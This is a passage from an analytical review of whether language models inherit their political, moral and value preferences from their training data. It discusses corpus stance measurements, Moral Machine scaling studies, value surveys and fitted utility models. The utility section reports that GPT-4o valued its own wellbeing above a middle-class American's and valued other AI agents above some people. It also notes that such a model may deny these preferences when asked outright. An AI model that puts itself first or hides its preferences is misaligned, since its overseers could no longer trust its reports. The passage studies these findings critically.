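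With only eight issues, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, and even high correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.91, and from 0.79 to 0.99 for one of 0.96. These intervals overlap too much to establish which stage of OLMo 3 matches its data best. Pythia's low correlation may just reflect noise in its answers, which often contradict each other when the wording changes.

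### What a match with a corpus can show

The revised paper's appendix gives document counts for every issue, and these yield the following stances. A positive number means that more documents support the policy than oppose it.

| Policy | The Pile | OLMo 2 main corpus | OLMo 2 supervised fine-tuning | OLMo 2 preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
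| Liberal society | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |
| Free-market economics | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.47 | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.78 |

In the paper's scheme, the left supports the first four policies and opposes the last four, and every column follows that pattern. A hypothetical respondent who took the left's side on all eight with equal force would score 1 on the first four and −1 on the rest. Without having read any of the training data, this respondent would correlate with OLMo 2's main corpus at 0.93, about as well as real OLMo models correlate with their own corpora. The eight issues therefore show little more than that the models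 and their corpora lean left. Xu and colleagues' 32 cases are harder to match by accident, which may be one reason their correlations are lower.

The corpora are also too similar for anyone to tell which one a model follows. The four pre-training collections in the revised paper have an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which different teams built for different models, correlate at 0.997. If a model correlates at 0.91 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.95 with another, the model must correlate with the other corpus at 0.73 or higher. Comparing OLMo with the wrong corpus would therefore still show a strong match.

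Because correlation ignores how extreme a model's answers are, both studies could also miss the kind of sharpening that reward training should produce.

Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that post-training by developers with similar outlooks does not fully explain the leaning. On most issues, their base models already lean the same way as the finished assistants, although much more weakly. This difference in strength is hard to interpret. Post-training may strengthen political opinions, or it may only teach a model to answer the same question consistently.

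Neither study changed the training text to see whether the models' answers would change, so neither tests whether the text causes those answers. The studies also provide little evidence about the effect of size. The closest comparison is between Xu and colleagues' two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Only the larger one correlates significantly with a group of respondents, the Democrats, but a single pair of models cannot establish a trend.

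### When a language model does the grading

Every estimate of a corpus's political stance so far relies on a language model to judge the documents, and the model's own associations may affect its judgments. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested four models, including Llama 3-70B, on 200 sentences about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The models classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. Each sentence was shown without a party name and with each of four parties' names. Ten people had done the same task in an earlier experiment.

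Adding the Greens' name to a sentence made a model about 46 percentage points more likely to call it positive, compared with 22 points for human coders. The names of the two centrist parties also shifted the models' labels but had no significant effect on the human coders' labels. Training documents are full of names like these, so a model grading them could score an article partly by the names in it, which would make the corpora look more partisan than they are.

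Xu and colleagues' study has another problem, because Llama-3-70B both graded the documents and answered the survey. If its political leanings affected its grades, the corpus would appear closer than it is to the model's own answers, and to those of any model with similar leanings. Checking 80 documents by hand limits how large this effect could be but does not rule it out.

Ceron and colleagues' revision shows that the measured political leaning of a corpus can depend on which model labels the documents. The pre-training corpora leaned against an open foreign policy when labelled by the earlier model, but in favour of it when labelled by the revision's newer models, as the table above shows. The labels also contain many errors. On 200 documents that people had labelled, Qwen3.6-27B, one of the newer models, had an average precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) of 0.77.

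Foreign policy is also a difficult case because the European statements are mostly about the European Union, whereas the documents deal more with the Middle East, the war in Ukraine and American trade. A model could reproduce the views in its corpus on all these topics and still appear to differ from it, because the comparison groups them all under foreign policy.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, another large web corpus, and used a grading model to judge documents from several political points of view. It found strong progressive leanings on social questions such as abortion and gay rights, consistent with Ceron and colleagues' results, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. In OLMo 2's main corpus, however, documents against free-market policies outnumber those in favour by about three to one. The corpora may differ on economics, or the two studies may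 have given their graders different instructions. The finding of a leftward lean on social questions seems more reliable.

### The dispute over post-training data

Xu and colleagues also compared OLMo's answers with the opinions in its post-training data and found no significant correlation. Ceron and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 for OLMo 3. The two results appear to conflict, and neither shows much about how post-training data affects a model's opinions.

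Xu and colleagues found documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the fine-tuning data and only 10 in the preference data. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant, so a correlation as strong as the one between OLMo-Instruct and Dolma would only just have reached the threshold. Their finding is therefore compatible with either no influence or a substantial one.

Ceron and colleagues have enough documents but cannot isolate their effect. In the table above, the counts for OLMo 2's main corpus correlate at 0.93 with those for the fine-tuning data and at 0.99 with those for the preference comparisons. A model that kept its pre-training opinions would therefore match the post-training data almost as well as one that had learned from it.

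The two kinds of data differ mainly in how one-sided they are. On environmental protection, the stance rises from 0.60 in the main corpus to 0.94 in the fine-tuning data, and on migration it moves from −0.17 to −0.67. For OLMo 3, the revised paper reports that stances were significantly stronger than in the pre-training corpora on five of the eight issues in the fine-tuning data and on three in the preference data. If post-training text influences a model's opinions, it should therefore make them more extreme without changing their direction, and a correlation would not detect that.

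A match with this preference data also does not show agreement with human raters, because the data reflects their preferences only very indirectly. For Olmo 3's Instruct version, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a large Qwen 3 model with answers from a very small one, and added pairs that a GPT model had judged. The developers' own judgement also shaped the training data for the Think version, from which they removed fine-tuning examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values too heavily.

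### Corpora that disagree

English web corpora are too similar to provide a good test of whether a model follows its own training corpus, but text in different languages can differ a great deal. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They identified matches by overlapping five-word sequences, so the measurement does not depend on a language model's political judgement. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the rate in Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

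If models adopt the opinions in their training text, the same model should answer more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In a blinded test, nine human annotators compared pairs of answers from commercial models and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time.

The same pattern appeared with questions from real users. Developers' post-training could also differ between languages, so this comparison alone does not show that the training text caused the pattern. However, the researchers got a similar shift when they trained an open model further on state-coordinated articles.

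They also studied 37 other countries in which one language dominates. Models were more favourable to a government in its country's own language than in English where the press was less free, but showed little difference where it was freer. In the Chinese audit, the gap between Chinese and English grew with model size. This fits the expectation that larger models make better use of clues in the prompt, in this case its language.

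## Moral dilemmas and value surveys across model sizes

Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's without seeing its training text, so they can test many more models, across a wide range of sizes. In dilemmas about driverless cars, larger models answer more like the average person. But the smallest models are further from people than random answers would be, and part of the closer agreement at larger sizes probably comes from models losing crude answering habits.

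### How people answered

For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors to a website. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the visitor chooses who dies. In one, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

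Most dilemmas contrast two groups on one of six character factors: species, number, age, social status, fitness or gender. Three more factors vary at random: whether the car has to swerve, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

The researchers summarise each factor with an average marginal component effect, which is the change in a group's chance of survival when only that factor changes. Suppose a respondent faces 200 dilemmas between children and elderly people, and spares the children in 90 of the 100 where they cross on green and 50 of the 100 where they cross on red. The children survive in 70% of the dilemmas and the elderly people in 30%, so the effect of age is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The effect is "marginal" because it is averaged over the traffic lights and everything else that varies. This average isolates the effect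 of age only if nothing else in the dilemmas is correlated with age.

| Preference | Human effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.35 |
| High status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

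Awad and colleagues report the values for age and staying on course, and the other values are approximate readings from their chart. An effect of 0.49 means people spared the young about three times out of four, and an effect of 0.06 means a 53/47 split.

### Seventy-five model configurations

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave written versions of these dilemmas to 75 model configurations ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering). Standard models received 10,000 dilemmas each, and reasoning models received only the first 5,000 because they take longer to answer.

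Each configuration gets nine effects, m₁ to m₉, which the study compares with the human effects h₁ to h₉ using the Euclidean distance,

D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)².

This is the straight-line distance in nine dimensions. It is 0 if all nine of the model's effects equal the human ones, and it grows if the model's preferences are weaker or stronger than people's, or reversed.

Distance (D) fell with the number of parameters (S) roughly as a power law, D ∝ S^−0.10. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take about a thousand times as many parameters. An earlier study of 52 models by Takemoto and a colleague also found that distance fell with size among the open-source models.

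The power law has an R² of 0.50, so model size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance. A logarithmic curve fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.47. The data therefore support a slow decline much more strongly than they support this particular formula, and extrapolating to larger models would be risky.

Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, mainly when the models were small. According to the fitted coefficients, it reduces the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and the advantage disappears by 1,000 billion.

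Release date made no significant difference once the analysis allowed for size. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear, even if developers were steadily improving their alignment methods in ways that affect these dilemmas. The estimate is compatible with models of a given size getting anywhere from 8% closer to people to 13% further away each year.

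### What a coin would score

A model that flipped a coin for every dilemma would have nine effects of zero. Its distance from people would be the length of the human vector, √Σhᵢ², which is about 1.07 with the values in the table above. Chance variation would hardly change this distance, because the effect of each character factor is estimated from well over a thousand dilemmas.

The fitted trend falls from about 1.39 at one billion parameters to 1.11 at 10 billion and 0.71 at 1,000 billion. It crosses the coin's score at around 15 billion, so a typical model smaller than that is further from people than a coin is.

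Falling noise therefore can't explain the whole trend. Replacing a share of a model's answers with coin flips would shrink all nine effects proportionally towards zero and move the distance towards 1.07, the value for pure coin flipping. A noisy copy of a large model could reach that distance but not exceed it, so something systematic must push the smallest models beyond it.

Noise could explain much of a score below 1.07. A model that answered exactly as people do in a third of the dilemmas and chose at random in the rest would score 0.71, the same as the fitted value at 1,000 billion parameters. Larger models could therefore have much the same preferences as mid-sized ones but apply them more reliably. This would fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable.

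Several quite different ways of answering produce similar distances:

| Way of answering | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Matches people on species and number, flips a coin on the other seven factors | 0.73 |
| Flips a coin on everything | 1.07 |
| Always takes the human majority's side on the six character factors, neutral on the other three | 1.65 |

Even the largest models, with a fitted distance of 0.71, are barely closer to people than the model in the first row, which shares two human preferences and has no others. The last row shows the effect of the sharpening that reward training should produce. A model that always sided with the human majority on the character factors would still be much further from people than one that answered every dilemma by coin flip. If it then answered 63% of the dilemmas by coin flip, its distance would fall from 1.65 to about 0.57.

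*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports that models' answers to moral dilemmas moved closer to people's when the models were made less certain with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, had found that GPT-4 shared people's broad preferences but held several of them more strongly, including sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Noise can bring a model like that closer to people by weakening its preferences, so a smaller distance from people's answers isn't necessarily a sign of more reliable judgement.

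### Answering habits that look like values

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) identifies a likely reason why small models do worse than chance. The models had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2", and the program that generated the dilemmas for the 2023 study distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in about three quarters of the dilemmas about number, and spared the pets in about three quarters of those about species. The dilemmas about age, status, fitness and gender were similarly uneven.

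A model that always replied "Case 1", whatever the scenario, would therefore appear to have moral views. Its effect would be about +0.5 for saving more lives and about −0.5 for both humans over pets and the young over the elderly. Even if it counted as neutral on the other three factors, its distance from people would be about 1.7. Always replying "Case 2" would give a distance of about 1.6.

Awad and colleagues had avoided this problem with their human visitors by randomly switching which outcome appeared on the left.

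Some small models do have habits this strong. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas, a version of OLMo with only supervised fine-tuning chose Case 2 in 99% of them. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters chose Case 1 in 46% and Case 2 in 53%. If such habits weaken as models grow, the measured distance will fall even if the models' values stay the same. Takemoto's 2026 study follows the 2023 procedure for generating dilemmas and doesn't mention rebalancing them, so its trend probably includes some of this effect.

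The trend probably wouldn't disappear with balanced dilemmas, but it would be flatter, because small models would tend to start nearer to 1.07 instead of above it. In Oh and Demberg's rerun, the OLMo models had effects near zero on many factors, as random choices would, while Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences on several.

The same researchers also asked four models about each dilemma in 16 versions, changing details such as the labels, the order of the cases or the punctuation. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters never gave the same answer to all 16 versions. Llama 3 with eight billion did so for 1.3% of the dilemmas, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion for 12.6%. Even 12.6% is low, though random answers would almost never agree across all 16 versions. The 70-billion-parameter model was most consistent about sparing more lives and sparing humans over pets, the two strongest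 human preferences.

Larger models could also come closer to human preferences by understanding the dilemmas better. PaLM 2, an older Google model, slightly favoured saving the smaller group in the 2023 study. When asked why, it often wrongly replied that its choice would result in fewer deaths. The negative effect of group size on its choices thus reflects a failure to compare the groups, and its stated principle was the same as most people's. A larger model that applied this principle correctly would move towards the human average without acquiring a new value.

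### The people and models behind the numbers

The human figures come from people who chose to play what Awad and colleagues call a "serious game". Nobody sampled these players to represent a country or the world, so they are only a loose population baseline, and Takemoto notes that they were mostly from Western countries. Awad and colleagues also found three clusters of countries with substantially different preferences, and the global average hides these differences. A model could match one cluster well and still be some distance from the average.

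The game suggests that people want cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) attributes this apparent preference for inequality to the forced choice between two groups, and reports different results with a revised format.

This matters for models whose developers trained them to treat people equally. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving says that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. A model that followed that rule for age, status, fitness and gender, and matched the human average exactly on everything else, would have a distance of 0.63, nearly as large as the fitted value for the biggest models. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from a principle that many people endorse when they aren't forced to choose.

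The choice of models also limits what we can infer about inheritance from the trend. Takemoto gave priority to models trained to follow instructions, because base models often reply unreliably to conversational prompts. This leaves largely untested the prediction that base models match their corpus more closely as they grow. The improvement could come from pre-training, from post-training that works better on larger models, or from both. The study also didn't measure the preferences expressed in the training text, so we can't tell from it whether they match the human average.

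OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so the study used uncertain estimates for their models from a paper about detecting errors in medical notes. Larger models also tend to get more training and more attention from their developers. Takemoto's analysis allows for differences between model families, but it can't separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of other factors that increase with it.

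A smaller problem is that the analysis drops invalid replies, including refusals. A refusal may express a view about the dilemma, but it doesn't affect the measured distance between model and human preferences. In the 2023 study, Takemoto left out the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because it gave almost no valid answers, while the seven-billion-parameter version gave them about 80% of the time.

### Surveys and questionnaires

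Surveys cover a wider range of values than dilemmas about car crashes do. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses 144 questions from the World Values Survey, with more than a thousand respondents in each of 66 countries. It scores each model as 1 minus the average normalised Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 0.862, and two older models, GPT-3.5 and Aya-23, had the lowest.

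Scores differed by country as well as by model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.786 against Egypt. For most countries, the average of all countries' answers was a better match than the model, so even a score near 0.9 can be worse than this simple baseline.

Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also gave answers closer to people's on a global values survey, with one exception. This trend is in the same direction as the Moral Machine trend. Comparing sizes within Qwen2.5 isolates the effect of size better than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, because models in one family share much of their training recipe.

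Liu and colleagues, however, had models state a percentage for every option, such as 31% for the first and 4% for the second, instead of choosing one. The models first saw five examples of such answers. This task is closer to estimating public opinion than to expressing a view, and larger models may do it better because they contain more information about what people think. Estimating the public's answers better does not necessarily mean giving more similar answers. Of the Olmo models that played survey participants, the larger one was better at estimating the public's answers but worse at reproducing them.

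Models' willingness to endorse limits on human rights, however, was unrelated to their size. On Value Portrait, a benchmark of basic human values, larger models had more uneven scores, higher on some values and lower on others.

The human rights result is a rate of endorsement, not a distance from a human baseline. If people are divided about emergency restrictions, for example, a model could move closer to the human baseline by endorsing more restrictions or fewer, depending on where it started. Developers also have strong reasons to train models of every size on such questions, which could hide any effect of scale. Questions that hint at the user's view could pick up sycophancy, which may also change with model size.

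A model can become more uneven and more like people at the same time. Random answers treat all nine Moral Machine factors the same, whereas the human effects range from 0.06 to 0.58, so a model that starts out answering at random has to become more uneven to approach them. Larger models' unevenness on Value Portrait brings them closer to people only if they give high scores to the values that people rank highly, and the spread of the scores isn't enough to tell whether they do.

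## Utilities fitted to choices between world outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes as different as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", whereas a survey or a set of dilemmas usually covers one kind of question. They found that a single ranking of outcomes could mostly account for the choices of the most capable models. This is their main evidence that models form value systems of their own, but the analysis doesn't compare the models with people.

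### From choices to a ranking

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 outcomes, each a short sentence about the world or about "you". Examples include a 10% fall in global poverty, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's and Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs. They tested 23 models. Each prompt presented two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world, and asked the model to reply with the letter of the implied state it would prefer. The model answered ten times with the outcomes in each order, because some models tend to favour a particular letter. The researchers interpret that habit as a way of expressing indifference, but this interpretation is open to dispute.

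Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers fitted their rankings to a selection of 8,965. A program chose most of these as it went along, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had appeared in few pairs so far. The researchers tested the rankings on other pairs, drawn at random.

To turn choices into a ranking, they used a model that goes back to a 1927 paper by Thurstone, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) recounts. It assumes that the value of an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the outcome's utility. The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that x's value comes out higher on that occasion:

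P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a utility of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the discovery of a new species has 0.4 and 0.8. The difference in utility is 0.6, the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73. The model should therefore choose the fall in poverty 73% of the time. Fitting works backwards from the answers. A program adjusts the 500 means and 500 standard deviations until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed shares.

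These utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, would leave all the predicted choices the same.

The related Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score s and uses a slightly different curve:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sₓ − sᵧ))).

Here a score gap of 0.97 gives the same 73%. This model is simpler because an option has no standard deviation of its own. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) notes that reward models have the same structure. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, followed up with the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which uses Bradley–Terry scores to show how models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 rank people, companies and countries. The dashboard converts the scores to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a gap of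 0.97 is about 169 points.

### What changes with capability

Mazeika and colleagues describe their results as trends with scale, but they plot them against MMLU score, not parameter count.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence (share of answers going to the favoured outcome) | 0.87 |
| Frequency of cycles, on a log scale | −0.79 |
| Share of held-out choices that the utilities predict | 0.76 |
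| Error in valuing gambles with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing gambles with unstated odds | −0.68 |
| Share of open-ended answers that name the highest-utility option | 0.87 |
| Spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores | −0.98 |

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, average confidence was 90.3% and the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a comparison with a simulated model that answers at random. The simulated model's average confidence was 58.7%, about what 20 coin flips per pair would produce, and its utilities predicted 50.3% of choices. The reported cycle rates work out to about 33% for random answers and 2.5% for GPT-4o, although the text gives a rate below 1% for the largest models.

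Gambles provide a stricter test. Suppose $100 has a utility of 0.6 and $0 has a utility of −0.4. A model with the expected utility property would value an even chance of each at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.1. The researchers fitted utilities to gambles as they had to other outcomes, then measured how far the fitted utilities were from the expected values. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when a model had to work out the odds, as with the result of a future election. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this, because it spaces utilities only by how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another.

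When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The researchers also looked for utilities inside the networks with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the probe predicted choices barely better than chance. With 70 billion parameters, it was nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. However, this accuracy doesn't show whether the probe is detecting the model's own preferences or its knowledge of how good people would consider the outcome.

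As with cycles, sharper preferences alone would produce some of the improvement in fit, because chance would less often decide the majority of the 20 answers.

### Exchange rates

The most striking results concern how models value people's lives. The researchers asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each good X:

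U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The intercept b is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 = 0. The slope a measures how much the quantity matters. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same utility as a given quantity of another. Setting the two curves equal gives

N_Y = exp((a_X ln N_X + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y).

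Suppose both slopes are 0.25, and saving one life in Japan has a utility 0.576 higher than saving one in the United States. Saving one life in Japan then has the same utility as saving about ten in the United States, since exp(0.576/0.25) ≈ 10.

That is roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The model also valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, and it gave about ten Christian lives the same utility as one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked outright. In a separate test that measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some well-known people.

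A ratio of ten to one sounds like an extreme preference, but a fairly mild one can produce it. If the denominator in Thurstone's formula is 1, a utility gap of 0.576 means that the model chooses the Japanese life over the American one about 72% of the time. The exchange rate divides this gap by the slope and then takes an exponential, so the result depends heavily on the slope:

| Slope for both countries | American lives per Japanese life |
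|---|---|
| 0.125 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 |

The preference between one Japanese and one American life is the same in every row, and only the model's sensitivity to the number of lives changes. A huge ratio may therefore reflect low sensitivity to the number of lives rather than a strong preference for one country.

Even small differences between the slopes make the exchange rate change with the number of lives. Suppose the slope is 0.25 for Japan and 0.30 for the United States, and Japan's intercept is 0.5 higher. The model then values one Japanese life as much as 5.3 American lives. At 1,000 Japanese lives the rate falls to about 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and at a million it is 0.53, so the model favours Americans. A single exchange rate describes a model's preference at every quantity only if the slopes are equal.

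Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured how much these rates change with the task a model is doing. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for 50 outcomes to five models, and had each model choose either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering between categories of outcome held, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. With a slope of 0.25, a change in utility of only 0.23 produces a shift of that size, and the same change would turn an even split between two outcomes into 59/41. The rough order of a model's preferences is therefore much better established than any particular exchange rate.

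Another difficulty is that the prompts describe two observations without asking models to trade anything, so a model could choose whichever would be better news, given what it already assumes about the world. The conference paper acknowledges in its limitations that a model which believed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to the observation that it has been. A model could therefore prefer news of a rescue in one country without being willing to let people die in another.

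The finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is also ambiguous. One chart labels the entity "GPT-4o", but the plot of the underlying utilities labels it "You". In the text that models learn from, "you" almost always refers to a person, and other outcomes in the set, such as receiving a horse, make sense only for a person. GPT-4o may have answered partly as a person would, in which case its apparent selfishness could be an inherited preference.

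### Coherence is not divergence

Coherence measures can't show whether a model agrees with people. If one model ranked all 500 outcomes exactly as the public does and another always made the opposite choice, the second would prefer the asteroid impact to the kayak. Yet both would have the same confidence, the same rate of cycles and equally accurate utilities, and would do equally well on the gambling test.

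On average, GPT-4o gives 90% of its answers on a pair to one of the two outcomes. If the public splits 70/30 on a typical pair, the model differs from the public by at least 20 points, even if it always favors the majority's choice. Mazeika and colleagues used no human subjects, so their study doesn't show how the public splits.

To study political values, the researchers compared language models with simulated politicians. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions about 150 American policy proposals in the role of more than 30 politicians and typical party members. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of profiles differ. The first direction separated left from right and accounted for 74% of the variation. Most of the language models formed a tight cluster, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers.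 But Llama 3.3 70B is also one of the models being compared. If a model appears close to a simulated senator, this may partly reflect its similarity to Llama, and the real senator's views could be quite different.

Models most clearly resemble people in how they value delayed money. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various amounts one to 60 months later, then estimated the delayed amount that each model treated as equal to $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which money delayed by n months keeps a share 1/(1 + kn) of its value. With k = 0.05, money keeps 63% of its value after one year and 25% after five. An exponential curve removes the same share every month, so one that also left 63% after one year would leave less than 10% after five.

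People also tend to discount the future hyperbolically, and a hyperbolic curve tended to fit the answers of more capable models better (the correlation between the curve's error and MMLU score was −0.58). This is consistent with inheritance from human text, but the evidence covers only the shape of the curve, because the study doesn't compare the models' discount rates with human ones. Its main analysis also leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

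### Why models' utilities converge

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pre-training data makes the utilities of more capable models more similar, but they don't test this. They list only chat models, which have all gone through post-training. Developers often use similar post-training methods and sometimes the same data, so the similarity could come from that stage instead. Testing base models would help to separate the two explanations. If pre-training text is the cause, the utilities of base models should also converge as the models become more capable, and they should be especially close for models trained on the same corpus.

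Some of the convergence may also come from falling noise, which would raise the measured correlation between models even if their underlying preferences were no more alike. Suppose the true utilities of any two models correlate at 0.8, whatever their capability. If noise makes up half the variance in the weaker models' fitted utilities, the measured correlation between two of them will be about 0.4. If it makes up only 5% of the variance in the stronger models' utilities, the measured correlation will be 0.76.

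The correlation of −0.98 in the table probably makes the trend look more regular than it is. Each point averages over a model and the four models closest to it in MMLU score, so neighbouring points share most of their data.

Competent models' agreement on many of these outcomes is also unsurprising, since almost any body of human text treats less poverty as good and an asteroid impact as bad. This agreement is good evidence that models share common human judgements, but weak evidence about their preferences where people disagree. The method can detect disagreement, since the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

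Mazeika and colleagues softened their claim that models' values go beyond their training data when they revised their February 2025 paper for a conference. They originally described the utilities as "genuine" and remarked that utilities may not purely mirror training data. The conference version omits both the word and the remark, and moves the exchange rates to an appendix, but still states that the value systems "go beyond simply parroting training biases". Neither version measures the preferences in the training data.

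### Training a model on a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, which answered each of 12,746 questions about pairs of outcomes in the role of six citizens, whose ages, jobs, incomes and other traits came from US census records. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the questions so that its probabilities for "A" and "B" would match each outcome's share of the six votes.

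On the held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model also moved away from the cluster of other models on the political chart. The held-out questions are a fairly easy test because they draw on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly covers new pairings of familiar outcomes.

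This experiment shows one part of inheritance more directly than the trends do. The researchers trained a model on data from a chosen baseline, and the model's preferences moved close to that baseline. But the baseline was another model's simulation of Americans' preferences.

The simulated citizens voted without deliberating. The researchers randomly assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans, with no independents. They also instructed Llama not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. Without answers from real people, we can't tell whether this instruction corrected a leftward tilt in Llama's role-play or pushed the target to the right of the real public.

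### Replications and comparisons with people

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reproduced the good fit on newer models. It fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models, separately for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, with a minimum of 88.9%. They predicted choices almost as well for Qwen3.5 9B (93.6%) as for the larger Qwen3.6 Plus (95.6%). At least within these narrower sets of outcomes, a small recent model can have highly coherent preferences.

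Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferred outcomes work as incentives. They told a model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer, and they preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, they preferred work done under a direct instruction to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could notice. The rankings are evidently a better description of how models answer questions about outcomes than of what affects their effort. The experiment included no human writers, so it doesn't establish that people would respond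 differently.

Several rankings may also describe a model's choices better than one, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues. Trhlik and colleagues also found that sensitivity to context seemed to increase with capability. They had models compare countries on traits such as culture and democracy, and tested whether the answers differed between each pair of writing tasks. The difference was significant in 15 of 60 tests for Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the expectation that better text predictors use more of the clues in the prompt. A more capable model could therefore be more coherent within one prompt while varying more between prompts.

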